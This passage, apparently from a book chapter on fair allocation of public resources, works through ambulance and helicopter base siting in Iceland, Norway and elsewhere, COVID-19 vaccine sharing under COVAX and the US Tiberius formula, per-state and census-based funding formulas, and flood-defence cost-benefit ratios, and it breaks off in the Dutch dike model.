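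Under the last condition, an area counts as covered only if at least one open base can reach it in time. Everyone has a weight of one, as in the water example, but a person now gets the full benefit if they are within the time limit and none otherwise.

With a limit of 12 minutes, a family 13 minutes from the nearest base adds nothing to the total, and neither does a family three hours away. Cutting the second family's wait from three hours to 20 minutes would not improve a plan's score, but cutting the first family's wait by one minute would add the whole family to the total.

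A vehicle covers roughly the same area in its 12 minutes wherever it starts, so the base that adds most to the total is the one with the most uncovered people around it. Densely populated areas therefore get bases first. Remote areas come last, but they do get bases in this simple version, because a second base in a town that already has one adds nothing to the total.

An area with few calls gets its first ambulance later when the planner allows for ambulances being out on other calls. If each ambulance is busy for a fraction q of the time, and k of them can reach an area, the chance that at least one is free is 1 − q^k. The kth ambulance therefore adds aᵢ·(1 − q)·q^(k−1) to expected coverage, where aᵢ is the area's number of calls. Suppose a town has 1,000 calls a year, a valley has 100, and ambulances are busy half the time. The first ambulance in the town adds 500 calls to expected coverage,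 the second 250, the third 125 and the fourth 62.5. The first ambulance in the valley adds 50, so the town gets four before the valley gets any. If ambulances were busy only 15% of the time, the town would get two first.

### Helicopters in Iceland

Iceland has fewer than four people per square kilometre, and most of them live in the southwest, around Reykjavík. The only helicopter base is at Reykjavík Airport, and its coast guard crews rarely fly to emergencies in the north and east. Aeroplanes based in Akureyri, in the north, carry about 200 patients a year with life-threatening conditions. The median response time for these flights is 84 minutes, and local staff have to cope with limited means until the aeroplane arrives. In *Locating helicopter ambulance bases in Iceland* (2023), Gunnarsson, Björnsdóttir and colleagues asked where to base one, two or three helicopters.

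The researchers measured demand in two ways, by the population in each square kilometre and by the locations of 45,394 top-priority emergencies between December 2015 and August 2022. The candidate sites were 21 airports and airstrips. The researchers allowed 15 minutes for the crew to get airborne, assumed a speed of 220 km/h, and set limits of 45, 60 and 75 minutes from call to arrival. They ran every case twice, once with the Reykjavík base fixed and once as if no base existed, which made 18 combinations.

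For each combination, Gunnarsson and colleagues compared the maximal covering model with a "fringe sensitive" one. The second model also rewards coverage but adds a penalty for the response times of people outside the limit, so a 170-minute wait counts as worse than a 70-minute one. They gave the penalty a weight of 1,000 and coverage a weight of 1. This is their fair objective, though its fairness is modest because places with more demand still count for more in the penalty.

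The two models chose different sites in seven of the 18 combinations. With two bases and a 45-minute limit, the covering model put the second base at Sauðárkrókur in the north, which left the east of the country largely uncovered. The fringe-sensitive model put it at Grímsstaðir, farther east. By a rough estimate from straight-line distances and the study's speed, people in the eastern town of Egilsstaðir would wait about 80 minutes for a helicopter from Sauðárkrókur and about 40 for one from Grímsstaðir. Putting the base at Grímsstaðir would raise the wait in Sauðárkrókur from 15 minutes to nearly an hour.

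Gunnarsson and colleagues consider two bases and a 60-minute limit the likely case, and for it both models selected Húsafell in the southwest and Grímsstaðir in the northeast. But Grímsstaðir is a farm settlement with a very harsh climate and no services nearby, and nobody expects the Reykjavík base to move. The remaining options for the second base are Akureyri, a town of 20,000 with a hospital, and Egilsstaðir, where the surrounding region has little advanced emergency care.

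| Two bases | All emergencies within 60 minutes | Emergencies over 10 km from the Reykjavík hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Húsafell and Grímsstaðir | 97% | about 93% |
| Reykjavík and Akureyri | 94.2% | about 86% |
| Reykjavík and Egilsstaðir | 88.5% | about 72% |

The last column follows from the other figures in the study. Nearly 59% of the emergencies happened within 10 km of the national hospital in Reykjavík, and all three plans reach them in time. Few of those patients need a helicopter, since a road ambulance gets there sooner. Road ambulances handled 97% of all emergencies in the data. Counting the patients near the hospital makes every plan look better and the plans look more alike. Gunnarsson and colleagues noticed this and reran the models without these cases. The best sites for one or two bases stayed the same, but coverage from the existing base was poor.

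The 60-minute limit accounts for some of the difference in coverage between the Akureyri and Egilsstaðir plans. The towns are about 175 km apart, so a helicopter from either would reach the other in roughly 63 minutes. The 88.5% figure therefore excludes Akureyri's 20,000 residents because help would arrive three minutes late, and the 94.2% figure excludes Egilsstaðir for the same reason. With a 65-minute limit, the two plans would score much closer together, although no patient's wait would change.

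Gunnarsson and colleagues prefer the fringe-sensitive model for a country as sparsely populated as Iceland, and conclude that either Akureyri or Egilsstaðir would make an efficient and fair second base. Using the models to identify the fairer of the two sites would also require deciding how much coverage the east should have.

### A northern base in Vestfold

Vestfold, southwest of Oslo, is a smaller and denser region, with five road ambulance bases for about 231,000 people. Van den Berg, Fiskerstrand and colleagues (2019), in *Improving ambulance coverage in a mixed urban-rural region in Norway*, used nearly 38,000 urgent call-outs from 2013 to 2016 to look for better sites. Norway's response-time targets are 12 minutes in urban areas and 25 in rural ones. If an ambulance were always free at every base, the existing bases would cover 93.46% of the call-outs and the best five sites would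 cover 97.51%, a difference of about 380 call-outs a year.

Four of the five bases were already close to their best positions. The model moved the northernmost base west from the town of Holmestrand, towards a large rural area that no base could reach in time. Maximising coverage here favoured the more remote people. Holmestrand has fewer than 10,000 residents, so it is officially rural and ambulances are allowed 25 minutes to get there. An ambulance from a neighbouring base could reach most of the area in that time, so the town would still count as covered after losing its base, although its residents would wait longer. Van den Berg and colleagues point out that the move would also lengthen the average response time across the region.

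The hospital trust that runs the service found longer waits in Holmestrand unacceptable. When the researchers lowered the threshold for an urban area to 7,000 residents, Holmestrand came under the 12-minute limit. This change in definition alone moved the best site for the fifth base back towards the town, and the rural northwest did not get a base until a seventh was added.

These results assume that ambulances are always available. Van den Berg and colleagues also ran the model with realistic workloads, and found that a second ambulance in Tønsberg, the largest city, added more to the model's objective than a first one in the north. The table compares the number of ambulances on duty with the number the service would need before the model placed one in the north.

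| Time of day | Share of time busy | Ambulances on duty | Needed before one goes to Holmestrand (present bases) | Needed before one goes north (best five sites) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 15% | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Evening | 35% | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Day | 50% | 13 | 15 | 19 |

With the present bases, the north would have its own ambulance only at night. With the best five sites it would never have one, so the rural area would not get the large gain shown on the map. Expected coverage would still rise by four to five percentage points at all three times of day, because the other ambulances would be better placed. The researchers suggest a temporary northern base that opens whenever enough vehicles are free. Northern residents would then have the least protection at the busiest times, when ambulances from elsewhere are also most likely to be on another call.

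### Fewest deaths or equal access

Coverage is a proxy, and few people would defend a 12-minute cut-off for its own sake. Felder and Brinkmann (2002), in *Spatial allocation of emergency medical services*, describe the underlying choice as between minimising the death rate and providing equal access. An invented example shows why those aims lead to different base locations.

Suppose a service has ten ambulances for a city and a rural district. The city covers 100 km² and has 800 emergencies a year, and the rural district covers 400 km² and has 400. Assume the average wait in minutes is the square root of the number of square kilometres per ambulance, since an ambulance covering four times the area has to drive about twice as far. Assume also that each minute of waiting leads to one death per hundred emergencies.

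| Plan | Ambulances (city / rural) | Average wait (city / rural) | Deaths from delay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest deaths | 5 / 5 | 4.5 / 8.9 minutes | 72 |
| Equal access | 2 / 8 | 7.1 / 7.1 minutes | 85 |

The plan with the fewest deaths gives the rural district half the ambulances for a third of the emergencies, because every minute of waiting adds to the risk of death and the first few vehicles in a large area shorten waits a lot. Rural patients still wait twice as long as city patients. Under these assumptions, the wait varies inversely with the cube root of the density of calls, and the rural district has one-eighth of the city's density.

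Moving three ambulances out of the city makes the waits equal. This saves seven or eight lives a year in the rural district but leads to about 21 more deaths a year in the city. An eleventh ambulance would then save ten lives a year in the city but fewer than two in the rural district. Keeping access equal therefore means paying more than six times as much for each additional life saved in the rural district as in the city.

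The argument for the first plan is that thirteen more people die every year under the second, and that where they live is no reason to count their deaths for less. Some economists add that people choose where to live, so home buyers who settle beyond the suburbs have already weighed slower emergency services against whatever attracted them. *New and Fringe Residential Development and Emergency Medical Services Response Times* (Lambert and Meyer, 2008) describes this view and the reply that buyers often decide with poor information. Surveys show that most buyers look into schools and crime rates, but those who don't know the local ambulance times can't have accepted them. The argument from choice is even weaker for people who were born in a remote place or can't afford to leave it.

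Supporters of equal access can also question the assumption that a minute's delay does the same harm everywhere. Nguyen and Shenoy (2025), in *What Makes Rural EMS in the US a Health Equity Concern?*, note that in many rural regions the ambulance crew is often the first and most immediate contact for a patient with urgent needs. Where the nearest hospital is an hour away, a crew's late arrival may do more harm than in a city. If each minute of delay caused two more deaths per hundred rural emergencies, the plan with the fewest deaths would move one ambulance out of the city, not three.

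A planner who cared only about deaths, and who accepted the original figures, would have to count one rural life as at least five city lives to choose the equal-access plan. Hardly anyone believes that, so people who favour the plan more plausibly value something besides the number of deaths, such as every resident's assurance that help will come in time. That assurance matters even to the many who never need to call. Jagtenberg and colleagues report that Norway's health authorities regard helicopter ambulances as essential to equal access to specialised care throughout the country. A government that holds this view should still say how many lives it is prepared to give up for that assurance.

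Many rural areas rely on volunteer or part-time ambulance crews. Daberkow (1977), in *Location and cost of ambulances serving a rural area*, helped explain why by modelling the least-cost number and location of stations under different time standards, then checking whether each station could cover its costs. Volunteer and part-time crews make short waits cheaper to provide, but residents supply part of the service themselves.

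### What response-time targets leave out

Governments seldom adopt either aim directly. They set a time limit and a percentage, which turns the covering model's step into a public standard.

| Service | Time limit | Share to reach in time |
|---|---|---|
| England, life-threatening calls (former target) | 8 minutes | 75% of calls |
| Netherlands | 15 minutes | 95% of calls |
| United States, widely used standard | 8:59 urban, 14:59 rural | 90% of calls |
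| Norway, physician-staffed ambulances | 45 minutes | 90% of the population |

*Logistics for Emergency Medical Service systems* (Reuter-Oppermann, van den Berg and Vile, 2017) describes the English target for the most critical calls. Services had to reach 75% of these patients within eight minutes, but the misses did not have to be spread evenly between areas. Suppose a fifth of a service's critical calls come from the countryside. If it reaches 94% of urban patients and no rural patients within eight minutes, its overall score is 75.2%, and it passes. A manager who is short of vehicles therefore has an incentive to move one from a village where it rarely meets the limit to a town where it usually does.

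England replaced this target in 2017. For the most urgent calls, services must now respond in seven minutes on average and reach 90% of patients within 15. The average has no cutoff, so a patient who waits 40 minutes raises it more than one who waits nine. But it is taken over all these calls, and most calls come from towns, so a service can offset long rural waits by cutting a few seconds from many urban ones.

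Separate response-time limits for rural areas, as in Norway and the United States, keep good urban results from hiding delays in rural areas. But they also allow longer rural waits, so a town classified as rural can lose its ambulance base without the service missing a target, as the Holmestrand case shows.

Lambert and Meyer compared ambulance response times in the urban and outlying parts of 196 American counties, using 2002 records of fatal road crashes. Ambulances took an average of 6.01 minutes in the urban parts and 10.59 in the outlying parts. A 10% increase in density was associated with a response about 0.6% faster, after adjusting for land area, income, the number of emergency workers and the age of the housing. Because the records cover only fatal crashes, the figures may not represent emergencies in general. They also can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of decisions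 about where to keep ambulances.

### Survival and two-objective models

One way to repair the covering model is to replace its step with s(t), the probability that a patient survives a wait of t minutes. The planner then maximises Σ aᵢ·s(tᵢ), where tᵢ is the response time in area i. Chanta combined a survival curve with a measure of "envy", which is high when some zones get much worse service than others, and tested the result on data from Hanover County, Virginia. The model saved more lives than a version based on distance, and more than other common location models.

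A survival objective gives value to every minute saved, but more for some patients than for others. If the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest decays by about 10% a minute (an illustrative figure), cutting a wait from 12 minutes to eight saves about 15 patients in every hundred, while cutting a wait from 40 minutes to 36 saves fewer than one. A planner who uses this curve will improve service near the bases and do little for distant places, where most patients are already beyond help. The curve is flatter for injuries and illnesses that worsen more slowly, which gives distant patients a stronger claim. The condition chosen to represent all emergencies therefore partly determines which places get better service.

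Other planners keep coverage as one objective and add another for fairness. Chanta found that maximising coverage alone in a semi-rural county left most of its rural zones uncovered, and tried adding a second objective of reducing either the distance from uncovered zones to the nearest station, the number of uncovered rural zones, or the number of all uncovered zones. Chanta held one objective at a fixed level, optimised the other, and repeated this at different levels to produce a list of plans on the Pareto frontier between the two. Targeting distance gave the best results for people who remained uncovered, but targeting rural zones gave officials more plans to choose from.

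The same approach works within cities. In metropolitan regions, centres get better coverage than suburbs. *Fairness and Efficiency* studies these regions and adds either a maximin rule or a measure of inequality to the usual coverage objective. In *Measuring and Optimizing Accessibility to Emergency Medical Services*, Luo (2022) applied two such models to the Chinese city of Wuhan and its rural districts. One improved access for rural people outside the coverage limit, and the other narrowed the gap in coverage between town and country. Both covered fewer people in total, and most of the losses were in urban areas.

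Jagtenberg and colleagues measured this trade-off for Norway's helicopters, using the α-fair family of objectives from the water example. They defined a person's benefit as the probability that a helicopter from the nearest base arrives within 45 minutes. When eight bases were placed from scratch to maximise the average benefit, 13 of the country's 428 municipalities had no chance of a helicopter in time, and the far north was among the places left out. The number fell to 12 at α = 0.5, one at α = 0.7 and zero at α = 1. Setting α to 1 is of limited use in practice, because when there are too few bases to reach everybody, every plan leaves some municipality with no chance and so gets the minimum score, and the planner can't use the score to compare plans.

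The layout of Norway's twelve bases does more harm than the choice of α. Six well-placed bases could match the existing twelve on a fairness-weighted score (α = 0.9). One base on the west coast was redundant. Moving it to an uncovered part of the north would score better on both the efficient and the fair objective, so officials could make that change without settling any dispute about fairness.

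The two objectives lead to different placements when there are too few bases to cover the whole country within the time limit. This was the case with a 30-minute limit, and Jagtenberg and colleagues added two more bases. Under both objectives, one went north of Oslo. Under the efficient objective, the other also went in the Oslo region, where it would improve service from moderate to very good for a large number of people. Under the fair objective, it went to the north of the country, where fewer people live and many had almost no chance of a helicopter within half an hour.

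## Vaccines and public funds shared out by population

The planners in Norway and Iceland used population figures to work out where a helicopter would help most. A simpler rule gives each country or state a share in proportion to its population. This rule doesn't maximise any total, so no region is left without a share for being more expensive to serve. But like a headcount, it doesn't account for how much danger each person is in. Governments used this rule to share out COVID-19 vaccines between countries and within the United States in 2020 and 2021.

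### COVAX's two phases

COVAX was a scheme for buying vaccines jointly and sharing them between countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) ran it with Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations. Richer participants paid for their own doses, and donors paid for the rest. In September 2020, before anyone knew which vaccines would work, WHO (2020) published the plan for dividing the doses in *Fair allocation mechanism for COVID-19 vaccines*.

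In the first phase, every participating country would get enough doses for 3% of its people, which in most countries would cover health and social care workers. More batches would follow until each country had enough for 20%. WHO chose 20% because in most countries it would cover those workers, people over 65, and younger people with illnesses that raised their risk of death. WHO knew the share of people at risk varied between countries, and described 20% as a minimum. Each government could choose whom to vaccinate.

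The second phase would begin once every country had reached 20%. If doses were still very scarce, countries at higher risk would get theirs faster. WHO proposed to judge risk by how fast the virus was spreading, whether influenza was likely to be circulating too, how much of the population the health system served, and how full the hospitals were. It left out death rates because countries recorded them too inconsistently.

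WHO had a formula based on need, but put it second. Its own ethics working group had instead recommended giving first priority to whatever would do most to end the pandemic, and second priority to the people most likely to become seriously ill. The group listed division by population only among other rules that might be considered fair.

### Tiberius and the American states

The United States government divided its doses by adult population, using a software platform called Tiberius. The Department of War's *Pro Rata Vaccine Distribution is Fair, Equitable* describes the calculation. Each week, officials entered the number of doses they expected from manufacturers and set aside about 5% as a safety stock. The software then divided the rest:

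doses for a jurisdiction ≈ 0.95 × expected supply × (its adults / adults in all jurisdictions).

The figures for states and large cities came from census survey data released in 2018. According to the Department of War's *Tiberius Platform Aids COVID-19 Logistics, Delivery*, the 64 states, territories and large cities decided which groups came first and which clinics got the doses. The federal formula therefore determined how many doses a state had, but not which of its residents got them.

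Even with this simple formula, officials had to decide whom to count, and where. Five federal bodies received their own shares. The Defense Department's population overlapped with those of the states and the veterans' health service, so officials settled on an approximate figure. The Indian Health Service asked 706 health facilities whether they wanted vaccines from it or from their state. Because tribes that chose the state might lose out, officials gave those states a supplement.

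Counting adults instead of residents also shifts doses between states. A state where 30% of residents are children gets about 10% less per resident than a state where 22% are. Counting only adults is easy to defend, since the first vaccines were not authorised for younger children. But the formula counted 25-year-olds and 85-year-olds equally, though their chances of dying from COVID-19 were very different.

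### Equal doses and unequal protection

Suppose two countries have 10 million people each and share 2 million courses of a vaccine that always works. Country A has 2.5 million people over 65, and country B has 500,000. In the coming wave, an unvaccinated person over 65 has a 2% chance of dying, and a younger one has a 0.1% chance. Both countries vaccinate their oldest people first.

| Rule | Over-65s protected in A | Over-65s protected in B | Deaths in both countries |
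|---|---|---|---|
| Equal doses per head | 40% | 100% | 46,500 |
| Doses by number of over-65s | 67% | 67% | 37,000 |

Under equal doses per head, country B gives half its supply to younger people while 1.5 million older people in country A get none. The last course used in country A prevents 0.02 deaths on average, and the last course used in country B prevents 0.001. A planner who judged by deaths and still chose equal doses would have to count a death in country B as 20 times as bad as a death in country A.

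Unequal infection has a similar effect, but it is harder to correct because outbreaks move. Take two other countries, C and D, each with a million people over 65, and a million courses to share between them. If the next wave will infect 20% of unvaccinated older people in C and 5% in D, equal shares leave 125,000 of them infected, and sending everything to C leaves 50,000. But if the wave reaches D before the doses arrive and the two rates swap, sending everything to C leaves 200,000 infected, while equal shares still leave 125,000. On average, following the forecast leads to fewer infections if it is right more than half the time, though a planner who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome may still prefer equal shares.

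In US data from 2020, Black and Indigenous people made up 15.5% of the population but 24.6% of COVID-19 deaths, or 28.7% after adjustment for age. *Do Black and Indigenous Communities Receive their Fair Share of Vaccines* (2020) estimated who would get the first doses under 2018 federal guidelines. It found that these groups' share of doses would be higher than their share of the population but well below their share of deaths. Among the states, New York and New Jersey would receive the least relative to their deaths. Past deaths are also only a proxy for need. A state that has already had a severe wave may have more people with some immunity, so it may benefit less from the next dose than its death toll suggests.

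### The dispute over equal shares

In *An ethical framework for global vaccine allocation*, Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) criticize the population rule, arguing that equal concern for people doesn't require treating countries identically when their situations differ. Nobody would think it right to share out HIV drugs by population when some countries have far more HIV than others, and aid agencies generally respond to the severity of a problem.

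The Fair Priority Model, proposed as an alternative to sharing vaccines by population, has three phases. In the first, doses go where each one saves the most years of life, with a death at 30 counting for more than a death at 80. These years are calculated from a single reference table, based on the lowest death rates seen anywhere in the world, so saving a 30-year-old counts the same whatever the country's life expectancy. The second phase adds economic harm, measured by how much a dose would reduce poverty and how much national income it would save. In the third, countries with the highest transmission come first, until every country has enough vaccine to stop the virus spreading.

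Emanuel and colleagues also reject allocating vaccine by each country's number of health workers, over-65s and people with chronic illnesses. Poorer countries have fewer doctors and fewer old people, partly because more of their citizens die young, so this rule would give them less vaccine. The same objection applies to the second row of the table above. If country B has few old people because its health system is weak, allocating doses by the number of over-65s penalises it for that weakness.

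The economic part of their model has a similar difficulty because it counts national income in absolute terms. A dose that prevents a month of lost work saves far more income where wages are high. The poverty measure favours poorer countries, but Emanuel and colleagues leave the relative weight of the two measures to later judgement, and that choice could determine whether a rich or a poor country comes first in the second phase.

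WHO defends population shares partly as a way to persuade countries to join COVAX, which was voluntary. A government that knew in advance how many doses it would get had more reason to sign up, and manufacturers would know roughly where their products were going. A country that expected to come last under a formula based on need might have stayed out and bought its own doses, and COVAX would have lost its contribution. Many governments made their own deals anyway. The Pulitzer Center quotes WHO's Mariângela Simão calling such deals "a danger in a way" to the plan.

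Uncertainty also supports the population rule. In September 2020 nobody knew where the virus would be spreading when the first doses arrived, or whether the vaccines would prevent infection or only illness. Population figures were immediately available for every country, while a measure of need would take time to agree on and soon be out of date. Emanuel and colleagues reply that every serious attempt to respond to need requires estimates, and that the population rule avoids them only because it doesn't measure what matters.

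They also expect little cheating under their model, because a government that exaggerated its outbreak to get more vaccine would frighten investors and visitors. Honest errors seem a larger problem. A country that tests few people and registers few deaths would appear safe, so a formula based on recorded harm would send its doses to other countries. Allocating doses by population protects such countries if their populations have been counted.

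Other critics think the Fair Priority Model departs from equality in the wrong way. *Combatting Covid-19* calls it "gratuitously and unethically selective" and objects to its treatment of early deaths as worse than later ones. On this view, an 80-year-old's life has as strong a claim as a 30-year-old's, and counting years of life lost wrongly gives the older person less weight. Allocating by population doesn't settle the disagreement, because each government must still choose between the old and the young.

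A vaccine allocation can give some groups priority and still treat places equally. *Ethical allocation of scarce vaccine doses* states the requirements of an influential ethical framework, including these two, as formal axioms. It proves that exactly one method of allocating doses across territories satisfies them all, and that this method differs from those governments had used.

### What the models estimate

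The number of extra deaths from sharing doses by population depends on the planner's other assumptions. In *Within-country age-based prioritisation, global allocation, and public health impact of a vaccine* (2021), Hogan, Winskill and colleagues simulated the allocation of the 2 billion doses that COVAX hoped to have in 2021, enough after wastage to give 850 million people two doses each. They sorted countries into four income groups and gave each group the age structure of one typical member, such as Malta for high-income countries and Madagascar for low-income ones.

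The researchers modelled a vaccine that prevented 90% of infections and many of the severe cases that remained. They assumed that countries finished vaccinating by the end of February 2021 and only then relaxed restrictions, after which each case would infect two others in a population without immunity. In the model, hospitals in poorer countries could run out of beds.

| How countries share the doses | Who comes first within a country | Deaths averted per million people in 2021 |
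|---|---|---|
| High-income countries first | All ages alike | 513 |
| Poorer countries first | All ages alike | 597 |
| By population | All ages alike | 650 |
| By population | Over-65s | 1,324 |
| By number of over-65s | Over-65s | 1,386 |
| Optimised between and within countries | Varies | 1,672 |

When doses were shared out by population, vaccinating older people first doubled the number of deaths averted. Sharing doses out by the number of over-65s instead added less than 5%. On these figures, the decisions that COVAX and Tiberius left to governments mattered more than the formula for dividing doses between places.

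Hogan and colleagues conclude that allocating vaccines by population comes close to the best possible result. This is true in relative terms, since it achieves about four-fifths of that result, but the remaining fifth amounts to roughly two to three million deaths worldwide in the model. The population rule accounts for only part of this gap, because the best allocation also makes better choices of age groups within countries.

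The optimised plan favours high-income countries, which a critic of equal shares might not expect. These countries have 16% of the world's people and get 33% of the doses, because they have the most old people and because, with that many doses, they can vaccinate enough people to slow the spread. The result changes when the planner counts years of life, as the Fair Priority Model does in its first phase.

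| Income group | Share of world population | Share of doses, counting deaths | Share of doses, counting years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15.9% | 33.2% | 33.2% |
| Upper-middle | 37.3% | 27.9% | 5.5% |
| Lower-middle | 38.1% | 32.6% | 35.8% |
| Low | 8.7% | 6.2% | 25.6% |

Low-income countries gain a great deal from the change, while upper-middle-income countries lose, ending up with enough vaccine for 1.7% of their people. These shares depend heavily on the assumptions. If hospitals in poor countries never ran short of beds, the low-income share would fall to 3% in the version that counts deaths. If countries kept stricter controls after vaccinating, the high-income share would fall to 14%, slightly less than those countries' share of the population. The assumption that the vaccine blocks 90% of infections is doubtful in hindsight, because later variants infected many vaccinated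 people.

Joshi, Rumpler and colleagues (2023) studied the same choice in a simpler setting in *Comparative performance of between-population vaccine allocation strategies*. Their model has two populations, and in most versions the aim is to minimize infections. If each case infects two others at first, an outbreak can't grow once half the people are immune. Suppose there are enough doses for a quarter of the people in each of two equally sized towns. Equal shares slow both outbreaks, but giving all the doses to one town covers half its people and can stop its outbreak almost completely.

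The simplest version of the model therefore often favours a very unequal split. When doses are scarce and two towns differ in size, the smaller town should get all of them. If one town already has some immunity from past infections, it tends to come first, because it needs fewer doses to reach the threshold. People in the other town are no less at risk, but a dose there prevents fewer infections overall.

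These unequal plans usually gained little, and the advantage shrank or reversed once Joshi and colleagues made the model more realistic. Equal shares did better when infected people mixed between the towns, when each town vaccinated its high-risk residents first, or when vaccination was slow and began after the outbreak. An unequal plan also depends on estimates of how fast the virus spreads and how many people are immune, and wrong estimates can make it worse than equal shares. The model omits distancing measures and fading immunity, and covers only two populations. It supports equal shares as a safe choice when little is known about an outbreak, as was the case when WHO designed COVAX.

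An estimate for the United States suggests that a planner with more information could save more lives than one who allocates vaccines by population. *Where to locate COVID-19 mass vaccination facilities?* (2021) used a forecasting model to choose vaccination sites and divide doses between states, within limits that kept the split reasonably even. Its plan was estimated to save hundreds more lives than a population-based plan in each of seven states. One state had an estimated 85 more deaths, well within the model's margin of error.

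### What COVAX did next

In October 2021, COVAX stopped allocating doses by population for one round and sent them only to the countries with the lowest vaccine coverage. Malay Mail's *In a first, Covax to send Covid shots only to least covered* (2021) reports that under the earlier rule, richer countries that had already bought vaccines from manufacturers could still claim COVAX doses. According to FDAnews' *COVAX Reallocates COVID-19 Vaccines to Countries with Lowest Coverage*, COVAX expected to deliver 75 million doses to 49 countries that month.

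The old rule shared out doses by population, regardless of how many people already had a vaccine. Suppose two countries have the same population, one has bought enough vaccine for half its people, and COVAX has enough for another 10% of each. Equal shares bring the two countries to 60% and 10% coverage. Giving all the doses to the country without a deal brings them to 50% and 20%. Gavi's *Annex B* (2021) explains that the designers initially had little idea which countries would secure their own deals. It proposes that future allocations take into account total coverage and each country's capacity to use the doses before they spoil.

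That second condition avoids waste, but it can disadvantage countries with few clinics and refrigerators. Emanuel and colleagues accept such a condition if richer countries help poorer ones build the capacity they lack.

Some people were outside the national programmes. COVAX kept a reserve for refugees, asylum seekers and people in conflict zones, which its board financed by setting aside 5% of the fund for poorer countries. By 30 August 2021, Gavi had received four applications and approved one. Most manufacturers wanted protection against legal claims, which aid agencies could not give, and only three had agreed to waive this requirement. Most COVAX vaccines were therefore unusable in places that only aid agencies could reach, regardless of the size of the reserve.

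Every version of the formula also applied to only a small part of the world's vaccine supply. WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022* puts COVAX's approved allocations at 730 million doses, compared with about 8 billion doses people had received worldwide. Donors had reserved many of their doses for particular countries, which further limited COVAX's control over where doses went.

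*Optimizing global COVID-19 vaccine allocation*, a simulation of 148 countries, estimates that raising every country to at least 20% coverage would have averted about 69,000 deaths, while distributing the same number of extra doses in the existing pattern would have averted about 17,000. A minimum based on population would have saved more lives than the actual distribution and been more equal.

Under the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, WHO would distribute vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic emergency according to public health risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries. Participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their production of these products available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. COVAX's 20% was instead a share of each country's population.

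The agreement gives no formula for measuring risk or need, and leaves the details of the sharing system to an annex. The Assembly asked negotiators to submit the annex for its May 2026 meeting. The agreement could not open for signature until the Assembly adopted the annex, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

### Equal shares per state and an old census

Some public funds allocate money by place as well as by population. The United States' Rural Health Transformation Fund distributes $10 billion a year, half of it equally among states with approved applications. With all 50 states taking part, each gets $100 million a year from that half, which is about $135 per resident in Alaska and $2.50 in California. The other half depends on factors such as rural population and the states' own plans. Total first-year awards ranged from about $6 per resident in California to $368 in Alaska.

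These figures overstate the difference for the people the fund is meant to help, because most Californians live in cities and the gap per rural resident would be smaller. Equal shares also have a practical justification, since some costs of setting up a telemedicine network or a training programme are much the same in small and large states, and care in Alaska's remote settlements is expensive. But the fixed sum isn't based on either cost, so a small state with short distances gets as much from the equal half as Alaska does.

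South Sudan lacks an up-to-date population count. Its 60/40 formula for sharing public funds relies on a 2008 census, taken three years before the country became independent. Areas the government has created since then have no figures of their own in that census. War has also displaced millions of people, so the figures for older areas may be badly wrong too.

Suppose the census recorded 100,000 people in a county, and half of them now live in a new county formed from it. If officials keep using the old list of counties, the original county receives money for 100,000 people while serving 50,000, and the new one receives nothing for its residents.

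## Flood defences chosen by the damage they prevent

Flood planners usually estimate the cost of the damage that a wall or dike would prevent over its lifetime, divide it by the cost of building and maintaining the defence, and fund the schemes with the highest ratios. Even an out-of-date census gives every person it recorded the same weight, but under this method a person's weight depends on the value of what a flood would destroy around them, such as houses, factories and roads.

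### Two streets on the same river

Suppose a planned wall would protect n homes, each of which would suffer damage d in a flood, and would remove a yearly flood risk of p. If A converts a yearly saving into a lump sum over the wall's lifetime, and the wall costs C, then

benefit-cost ratio = A·p·n·d / C.

The two invented streets below have the same flood risk and number of residents, but the houses in one are worth three times as much. The example assumes that damage is proportional to house value and that A is 25.

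| | Dearer street | Cheaper street |
|---|---|---|
| Homes (residents) | 20 (50) | 20 (50) |
| Chance of a flood each year | 2% | 2% |
| Damage per home | £60,000 | £20,000 |
| Damage prevented over the wall's lifetime | £600,000 | £200,000 |
| Cost of the wall | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The agency builds the wall for the street with more expensive homes. However large its budget, it would not build one for the cheaper street, because that wall would cost twice as much as the damage it prevents. To have the same ratio of damage prevented to cost, the cheaper street would need a flood risk of 6% a year, or 60 homes behind the same wall. Ranking by this ratio therefore favours people who have more valuable property and live closer together. Real streets would probably differ less, since much of the difference in house prices is the price of land, which a flood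 does not destroy.

It makes sense to count money, because the £600,000 represents walls, furniture and working time that somebody would otherwise have to replace, and an agency that ignored such losses might protect a few gardens while a factory flooded. But the cost of the damage is a poor guide to how badly a flood hurts someone. A family that loses £20,000 and has no savings or insurance may end up worse off than one that loses £60,000 and recovers it from insurance, and both may be out of their homes for the same length of time.

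### The Dutch dike model

Dutch planners have weighed the cost of dikes against flood damage since the 1950s. After a flood in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people, a state committee asked the mathematician David van Dantzig to work out the best height for a dike. According to *Dutch risk-based flood protection program* (2016), the committee's analysis covered Central Holland because it was the most densely populated area. The legal standards ranged from 1 in 10,000 a year in Central Holland to 1 in 250 along the upper Meuse.

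In 2008 a second committee recommended making the standards ten times stricter everywhere, because the population and the economy had grown so much. The estimated cost was €11.5 billion. The government had also commissioned a cost-benefit analysis, which Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues (2014) describe in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*. Their model decides when to raise each dike, and by how much, over at least 300 years. For a single stretch of dike it has three parts:

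- The yearly flood probability is P(t) = P₀·e^(α(ηt − h)). Here h is the height added so far, η is the rate at which the water rises, and α measures how quickly extra height reduces the risk.
- The damage from a flood is V(t) = V₀·e^(γt + ζh). It increases with economic growth (γ) and also with the height of the dike (ζ), because a higher dike lets in deeper water when it breaks.
- Raising the dike by u costs (c + b·u)·e^(λh), so each further step costs more than the last.

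The model minimises the sum of these building costs and the expected damage, P·V, with future amounts discounted. Each upgrade has a fixed cost, so the cheapest plan is to raise a dike in large steps many years apart. Flood risk drops after each step and then gradually rises again.

A simplified version without growth or steps makes it easier to see who gets more protection. Let K be the cost of making floods ten times less likely, and r the yearly cost of capital. Reducing the flood probability from P₀ to P then costs r·K·log₁₀(P₀/P) a year. Adding the expected damage and finding the minimum gives

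P = r·K / (2.3·V).

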